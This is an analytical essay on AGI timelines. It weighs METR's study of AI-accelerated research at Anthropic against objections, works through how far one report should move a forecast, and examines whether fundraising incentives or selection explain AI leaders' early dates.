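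When a company's researchers become more productive, it has good reason to buy them more computers, because they have more ideas to test. Anthropic has probably done this. In a model by Greenblatt that Tadepalli uses, doubling the growth rate of experimental compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI gives researchers no extra help. That would account for about a quarter of the rise from 1 to 1.9, more than the 20% METR left for everything except AI.

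In a second post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) put AI's share at less than half. This is an inference about what Anthropic probably did, made without the company's figures for experimental compute. METR saw more, including how much training compute went to each area, so its 80% may reflect evidence that Tadepalli couldn't see.

What counts as "due to AI" is also debatable. If Anthropic bought the extra computers because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was indirectly responsible for the result. But whether the acceleration came from software or from extra computers still matters for predicting dates. Software can be copied at once, while chips cost money and take time to make, so an acceleration that needs ever more chips is easier to stop.

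### Are the staff estimates inflated?

Tadepalli's other main objection is to the staff's estimates of how much AI speeds them up. One way to test such estimates is to ask what people would give up to keep their AI. In Greenblatt's model, research output depends on labour raised to the power 0.55 and experimental compute raised to the power 0.45. If AI makes researchers seven times as fast, keeping it is worth losing 91% of experimental compute. By a similar calculation, Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best models. Tadepalli suspects that few people at Anthropic would agree to either trade.

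For its November report on research acceleration, OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute or staff they would give up to use the newest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. By Tadepalli's account, the median answer was 30% of the compute or 40% of the staff. In the same model, both answers imply that researchers work about 1.3 times as fast, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

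The 1.3 figure is relative to GPT-5.2, so it excludes any help researchers were already getting from that model. The median also doesn't show how much the heaviest users benefit. OpenAI's top researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, according to Udinmwen, though high spending doesn't prove a large benefit. Tadepalli accepts that the true speed-up was probably higher than the survey implies, but not by much.

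There is good reason to distrust answers to the simpler question, "how many times faster are you?" METR (2026) warned in May that people find complex quantitative questions hard to answer accurately, and it treated Anthropic's emoji polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli, for example, spent eight hours writing the explainer, which would probably have taken a full working week without AI. That is a fivefold speed-up, but only for one short stretch of work that suited AI well.

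In April, when staff at Anthropic were reporting a fourfold productivity gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* set out a clear test for such claims. A speed-up is fourfold if the company would be just as happy with no AI and employees who did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt thought a gain that large was very unlikely, but wrote that it would radically shorten his timelines if it were real. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much AI speeds up work inside Anthropic, and a better survey of its researchers could settle some of it.

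Google DeepMind's recent progress also fits badly with the idea that AI-assisted research now decides who leads. Tadepalli argues that its newest Gemini models caught up with the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic, even though the company's results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. However, Google DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

### From AI research to everything else

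METR's study covers progress on well-specified tasks and the automation of AI research. Even if all its findings are right, they don't show that an AI able to take over AI research would soon be better than top experts at other work. In the AI Futures Project's model, getting from an SAR to TED-AI mostly takes more AI research, so anything that speeds up that research brings both milestones closer.

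People who expect AGI late often reject that step because they think progress outside AI research will depend on things that more research can't quickly supply, such as data from hospitals, factories or courtrooms. Tadepalli finds this plausible but hasn't taken a firm side. Someone who already held this view has learned from METR that an SAR may arrive sooner, but has learned very little about TED-AI.

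This matters for comparisons with Amodei, whose definition of powerful AI requires it to outperform Nobel laureates in most relevant fields. His main technical doubt is about work that is hard to check, and METR also provides little evidence about such work.

### Had the companies already told everyone?

Mowshowitz was less surprised by METR's findings than by how many people they surprised. He asked whether those people had really needed "three people from METR" to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress. He had made his own large revisions months earlier.

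Much of the information was public. Six weeks before METR's study, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in a document about Claude Opus 5.5. On 6 September, OpenAI reported that many of its staff had the impression that AI agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress". Six days later, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down because he was worried about AI improving itself.

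Outsiders had already tried to draw conclusions from such statements. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer was producing eight times as much code per day as before, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) used the code figures to estimate that AI was more than doubling the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagreed, so the public information had not been enough to persuade even specialists.

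They had reasons to hold back. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, its August report put the speed-up below a factor of two, and METR had found Anthropic's earlier staff survey unconvincing. The main change in November was that an organisation with no AI product to sell had looked at the evidence and vouched for the claim. A statement can be public for months before anyone outside the company has good grounds to rely on it, so "private information" here includes both the facts a company keeps secret and the means to check what it says.

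### How far should one report move a forecast?

Suppose that in October a forecaster called Hana gives a 20% chance that AI will be able to take over AI research by the end of 2027. She thinks a report like METR's has a 60% chance of appearing if that is going to happen, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The report is therefore three times likelier if the claim is true. In 100 imagined futures, she would expect this:

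| | Report appears | No such report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research by the end of 2027 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| It doesn't | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

Once the report appears, only the 28 futures in the first column remain possible. The claim is true in 12 of them, so Hana's new probability is 12 out of 28, or about 43%. She has more than doubled her estimate but still thinks the claim is more likely false than true. To pass 50%, she would need evidence that is more than four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

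The factor of three is invented, and the objections to METR's study are arguments about how large that factor should be. If Hana decides that extra computers could easily have produced the same scores, she might lower it to 1.5, which would raise her estimate only to 27%.

Another forecaster, Lars, had taken the companies' September statements seriously and already gave the claim a 40% probability. He expected METR to find roughly what it did, so he considers the report only 1.2 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, and he moves to 44%. Hana and Lars end up with almost the same estimate, but Hana revised hers far more. This is close to Mowshowitz's complaint, because the size of someone's revision in November depends as much on what they had ignored or doubted before as on what METR found.

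### The panels nobody has asked again

Most of those who revised their forecasts in November were forecasters who follow AI closely and already expected it to advance quickly. LEAP's latest published AGI date comes from a survey conducted in April and May 2026, and the latest large AI Impacts survey is from December 2024. Neither survey can show whether economists, policy researchers or ordinary machine-learning researchers have read METR's study, or how they reacted to it.

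The median expert's answers in LEAP's forecast implied a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. If the experts were as persuaded as Hana, and judged METR's evidence three times as likely if AGI arrives by 2039 as if it doesn't, the first figure would rise to 43%. Scaling down the chances of later arrival to fit would move the 50% date 12 years earlier, to about 2045. That is a very large revision for one report, but the new date would still be about 17 years later than Amodei's.

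Private information from one company is therefore unlikely to explain most of that gap, unless it is far more persuasive to people who see it in full. METR's researchers did see it, but their study doesn't forecast future models, so it gives no dates to compare with Amodei's. The study also covers only Anthropic, and OpenAI's survey suggests a visitor at OpenAI might have found less.

If LEAP's next AGI date is much earlier, METR's study will be only one possible reason, since AI has also solved famous mathematical problems since the spring. LEAP could test the study's effect more cleanly by having half the panel read it before they answer. Better still, a few of the sceptical economists could spend 11 weeks at Anthropic themselves.

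## Do incentives explain the early dates?

If METR's findings can't explain most of the gap, the leaders' interests might. An early date could help a company raise money, hire people and influence governments, so leaders may exaggerate. They may also sincerely expect AGI soon, because people who do are the most likely to start a company to build it. Musk's predictions look like those of someone who loses little by being wrong. For Amodei and Hassabis, the evidence fits sincere belief better than exaggeration, though their dates could still be wrong.

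### What an early date is worth

AI companies need to raise enormous sums, and investors will pay more for a share of something they expect soon. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, when it published its S-1, the prospectus a company files with the US securities regulator before its initial public offering (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). SpaceX, which took over Musk's xAI in February, was seeking about $75 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.75 trillion (Wang, 2026, *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*).

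Early dates also help with hiring. An engineer with several offers has more reason to join a company if she thinks its staff will build AGI in three years rather than 30.

Governments listen to the executives too. Von der Leyen, for example, relied on their dates. The investor Marc Andreessen has accused some AI executives of spreading alarm for profit. In 2023 he wrote, as quoted by Fisher and Severini, that they would gain from regulation that created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" and kept out new competitors. Regulation looks more urgent if the threat is two years away than if it is 30 years away. But Andreessen invests in AI himself, so he has an interest in lighter rules.

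A leader may face very few consequences for getting a date wrong. From 2015 to 2025, Musk predicted almost every year that fully self-driving Teslas were about a year away, so the first prediction was at least nine years too early. He still took SpaceX public in June 2026, in the first of three huge AI share sales that Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*.

Musk's error with cars is much larger than the delays Todd found in AI leaders' recent predictions, so a chief executive can be far more optimistic than the recent AI record suggests. Short deadlines don't always reduce this optimism. Musk's predictions about cars had deadlines within about a year, and when they failed he made new ones.

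A company that acts on a wrong date can lose much more than its leader does. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and that some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at about $800 billion. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $800 billion is almost 12 years of revenue.

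Anthropic is therefore betting heavily on growth. But the bet could also pay off if AI became extremely useful without ever matching a Nobel laureate, so it doesn't show when Amodei really expects powerful AI. Mills adds that Anthropic had previously bought too little computing power. This could mean that its leaders didn't believe their own dates, but it could equally mean that they were being prudent, because a company that gives AGI even odds by 2028 still has to survive if AGI comes in 2033.

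### Selection without dishonesty

People choose jobs partly according to what they think will happen, which can fill a company with early dates even if nobody exaggerates. In 2023, about one in seven of the researchers whom AI Impacts asked for a year gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2030 or earlier. Take 700 researchers with that mix of opinions, and suppose the ones with early dates are ten times as likely to found or join a company that aims to build AGI:

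| 50% date for HLMI | Researchers | Chance of founding or joining | Number who do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 or earlier | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| After 2030 | 600 | 1% | 6 |

Ten of the 16 people in the company have a date of 2030 or earlier. The typical researcher in the survey who gave a year said 2043. Nobody in this example has lied or seen a secret model. The 10% and 1% are invented, but people with early dates would make up most of the company as long as the first figure was more than six times the second.

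Selection could therefore produce a large difference by itself, and some leaders predicted early dates before they had much to sell. Shane Legg has kept his date close to 2028 for more than a decade, including periods when few investors cared about AGI. Ray Kurzweil published his 2029 date in 1999 and now works at Google as an "AI Visionary", according to Fisher and Severini.

People who leave the companies provide another check, because they have less reason to exaggerate. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and still gives dates about as early as Amodei's. Geoffrey Hinton quit Google in May 2023 and signed a public warning about the risk of extinction from AI the same month, though the warning didn't depend on a date. Ilya Sutskever, who also left OpenAI, gives a range of 2030 to 2045, which is later than most leaders' dates, but he still has a commercial interest because he founded another AI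 company.

Belief and self-interest can also reinforce each other. Fisher and Severini describe a 1993 argument by the computer scientist Vernor Vinge that people would do anything to build superintelligent machines first because the winner would gain so much. Anyone who accepts this and expects AGI soon has to raise money quickly. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A leader who thinks this way will give investors early dates and believe those dates.

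### What the companies tell investors

A leader who exaggerates in interviews should be more careful in a prospectus, where false statements carry legal liability. At Davos in January 2026, Musk called AI data centres in space "a no-brainer" and predicted that within two to three years space would be the cheapest place to put AI. SpaceX was much more cautious in a filing that Reuters saw in April, warning that its plans for computing in orbit relied on unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability".

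Electrek (2026) found a similar contrast in SpaceX's plans for Terafab, a chip factory, and Macrohard, a project to create a software company run entirely by AI. SpaceX featured both in the summary of its May prospectus but disclosed elsewhere that the collaborations were in the "very early stages" and had no binding terms. Just over three months later, Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Electrek accuses him of repeatedly making grand announcements around the times he raises capital.

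These contrasts are weaker evidence than they seem. Wang explains that US law requires companies to list their risks, and that listing them also protects companies against later lawsuits. A lawyer might reasonably add "may not achieve" to a plan with a 90% chance of success. The wording leaves out Musk's confidence, but that doesn't show he privately expects a later date.

The warnings also concern data centres and factories, not AGI. The glossary of SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), an amended version of the prospectus, has entries for a catapult on the Moon and a civilisation that uses all the energy of its star, but no entry for AGI.

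Anthropic's prospectus is closer to what its leaders tell the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its models "increasingly perform our research", including its safety research. Anthropic also told investors that it might imminently reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Neither Mills's account nor Mowshowitz's list of ten main takeaways includes a date for powerful AI, so neither can be compared directly with Amodei's estimate of one to three years.

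Risk warnings are a poor guide to dates because a company can get into legal trouble for leaving out a danger, but rarely for mentioning one that never happens. If Anthropic warns that AI may soon do most of its research and this doesn't happen, few investors will have grounds to complain. They would have better grounds if the company had promised them profits from automating its research.

Anthropic seems to play down the danger of AI when it addresses investors. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan. Mills calls the prospectus's warnings the wildest in IPO history and reports that they run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But Mowshowitz, who has followed the company closely, thinks it played the danger down "quite a lot" and tried to sound like a normal business. If Anthropic can soften its warnings for investors, it could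 also exaggerate how soon transformative AI will arrive.

#### The revenue forecasts were too low

In 2025, critics of early AGI dates argued that the companies' revenue projections looked small for businesses about to transform the world. Anthropic reportedly expected $34.5 billion in 2027, and OpenAI expected $100–120 billion in 2029. One defence was that OpenAI thought investors wouldn't believe a higher figure. A critic replied that anyone making this defence was trusting OpenAI's predictions about AGI but not those about its own revenue.

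Anthropic's revenue projection was much too low. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the company earned almost half of what it had expected for all of 2027. If its leaders had been inflating forecasts to raise money, the revenue forecast would have been an obvious one to inflate.

A less flattering explanation for the low revenue forecasts is that companies like to beat their financial targets, so a low forecast can serve them as well as an early AGI date does. Revenue could also grow slowly before AGI and very fast afterwards, particularly if a company kept its best models for its own research. The revenue figures are evidence against a general habit of exaggeration, but they don't show that the AGI dates are honest.

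### Do the dates get earlier around fundraising?

Anthropic (2026) confidentially submitted a draft prospectus on 1 June. Three days later, it published *When AI builds itself*, an essay about AI automating AI research. Fortune (2026) noted that the company, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was urging an industry-wide pause while preparing to go public.

Anthropic had an incentive to publish an early date that week. In the essay, its timeline ended with AI agents building the next generation of models, a stage it dated "20XX?". In January, Amodei had written that this stage might be only one to two years away. The company had become vaguer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fundraising explained the early dates.

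Legal advice may be part of the reason. Companies preparing to sell shares have to be careful about publicity, and Anthropic's announcement of the draft included a notice that it wasn't an offer to sell securities. Private funding rounds may be a better test than an IPO, since companies can speak more freely around them.

The timing of Musk's most aggressive predictions also counts against this explanation. SpaceX went public in June, and he made these predictions in late August and September, first about all digital work and then about all fields. However, the head of a listed company always has some reason to keep the share price up, so his incentive didn't end with the IPO.

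OpenAI's behaviour fits the incentive explanation better. In October 2025, it announced its goals for an automated research intern and an automated researcher alongside plans for a $1.4 trillion expansion of its computing power. Altman needed people to believe that so much computing power would be useful, and the goals helped him explain what it was for. Parekh reports that OpenAI's IPO is now expected in 2027. If fundraising drives Altman's dates, he should start giving earlier or firmer ones as the IPO approaches.

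Hassabis has much less need to impress investors, because Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a large and profitable company. In January 2026 he gave later dates than Amodei, which fits the incentive explanation. But by October he had moved to much earlier dates, and no funding round explains the change.

Amodei's dates haven't moved earlier as the financial incentive has grown, either. His earliest date for powerful AI slipped by about a year while Anthropic became a much bigger business with far more to gain from optimism. A constant bias could still affect both dates.

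A few cases can't show whether incentives explain the early dates, because AI companies raise money so often that a critic can find a funding event near almost any interview. A proper test would list every dated prediction by each leader, including the vague and late ones, and check whether those made shortly before a funding round gave earlier dates than the rest.

### What people inside the companies say privately

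If deliberate exaggeration alone explained the 29 years between Amodei's date and the LEAP experts' date, Amodei would have to expect powerful AI in about 2057 while telling everyone 2028. That pretense would be hard to keep up in front of colleagues. If he were exaggerating this much, internal documents should be much more cautious than public ones.

METR saw one such document at Anthropic, the private version of the company's August report. It made slightly stronger claims than the public version about how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic had therefore played down evidence that makes early dates credible, although that evidence is not itself a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive.

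Anthropic's employees were even more enthusiastic when they estimated their own speed-up from AI in emoji polls, which were probably not meant to mislead investors. Their enthusiasm therefore seems sincere, though OpenAI's survey of its own researchers suggests that it may be excessive.

Employees have interests too. Many probably own shares, and people generally like to believe that their work matters. The polls also had no question about when AGI would arrive. An anonymous survey of employees' median dates, using Amodei's definition, would be a better test, especially if it included people who never speak in public. Private messages disclosed in lawsuits could also help, because the senders weren't writing for investors or an outside evaluator.

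### Early dates have costs

Predicting that AI will soon outdo everyone at everything could deter investors, because it gives governments a reason to step in. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks of investing in Anthropic. The company also warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident, which could deter investors too.

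Such warnings can also be used against the companies in court. In November 2026, nonprofits sued several leading AI companies to stop them from developing more advanced models, and cited the companies' leaders on the danger. The nonprofits would have had much less to cite if those leaders had always said AGI was 40 years away.

Andreessen thinks the largest companies want regulation, so under his theory this drawback is a benefit. The theory might explain why Anthropic called for an industry-wide pause. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic won't slow down by itself, so its rivals would have to stop too. But Anthropic has had a long legal fight with the US government over limits on military uses of its models, and nationalisation would cost its owners far more than a start-up competitor would. A company that wanted only mild, helpful rules would be taking a large risk by predicting such powerful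 technology within three years.

Amodei also has some protection from shareholders who might demand optimism. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the company's seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust whose members are supposed to have no financial stake can elect most of the board. Investors would therefore find it hard to replace him for giving a late date. But the special share carries no right to profits, so it doesn't reduce the money he could make from his other shares.

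#### When two companies wanted different answers

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft included a clause that would limit Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from a delay.

Early in 2025, Altman said AGI would probably arrive before 2029, while Microsoft's Satya Nadella proposed his test of 10% economic growth. That test would have been convenient for Microsoft, because AI could meet most definitions of AGI long before the world economy grew that fast.

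This is suggestive, but it's only one remark from each man, and both may have meant what they said. OpenAI also stood to gain under the clause from declaring that AGI had arrived, but not from predicting it for 2028. An early forecast would have given Microsoft advance notice to negotiate better terms. So the clause better explains disputes about what counts as AGI than it explains the dates.

### Outsiders have interests too

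A late date is usually safer for an independent forecaster's reputation. Someone who predicts AGI by 2028 may be embarrassed in 2029, but a prediction of 2060 probably won't be called too late until after the forecaster has retired. The 2022 tournament scored long-range answers against other forecasters' answers, so a participant with an unusual view could also score better by giving a conventional answer.

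Other groups benefit from early dates. The AI Futures Project became well known for a scenario with 2027 in its title, and would attract less attention if it expected AGI in 2060. But it moved its dates later in 2025, even though this made it easy for critics to say its prediction had failed, which suggests that this incentive is not the only influence on its forecasts. 80,000 Hours gives careers advice about AI, and that advice is more urgent if AGI is close. METR depends on donations, and donors who care about AI risk have more reason to give now if they think little time is left.

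Critics of the leading companies may have a stake in a different technology. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs is building systems around world models, so investors will find it more attractive if they believe that language models will soon reach a limit. He already held that view when he worked at Meta, so it looks sincere, as does the date Legg gave a decade ago. Academics who have spent years on other methods can have a similar interest, because that work may lose much of its value if larger language models are enough for AGI. That could have influenced some of the 76% of respondents to the 2025 AAAI survey who doubted that scaling up current approaches would be enough.

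Gary Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticising the AI industry's claims, so he had a position to defend when he called Eric Schmidt's forecast of a mathematical breakthrough "pure fantasy", even though he had no shares to sell. He was wrong about that forecast but largely right about Musk's shifting dates, so we can't tell from his interests which of his criticisms to believe.

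LEAP's dates are harder to explain by self-interest. The panelists come from such different fields that they would not all gain from AGI arriving in the 2050s, and the panel's prizes reward accuracy. Their dates may still be wrong for other reasons.
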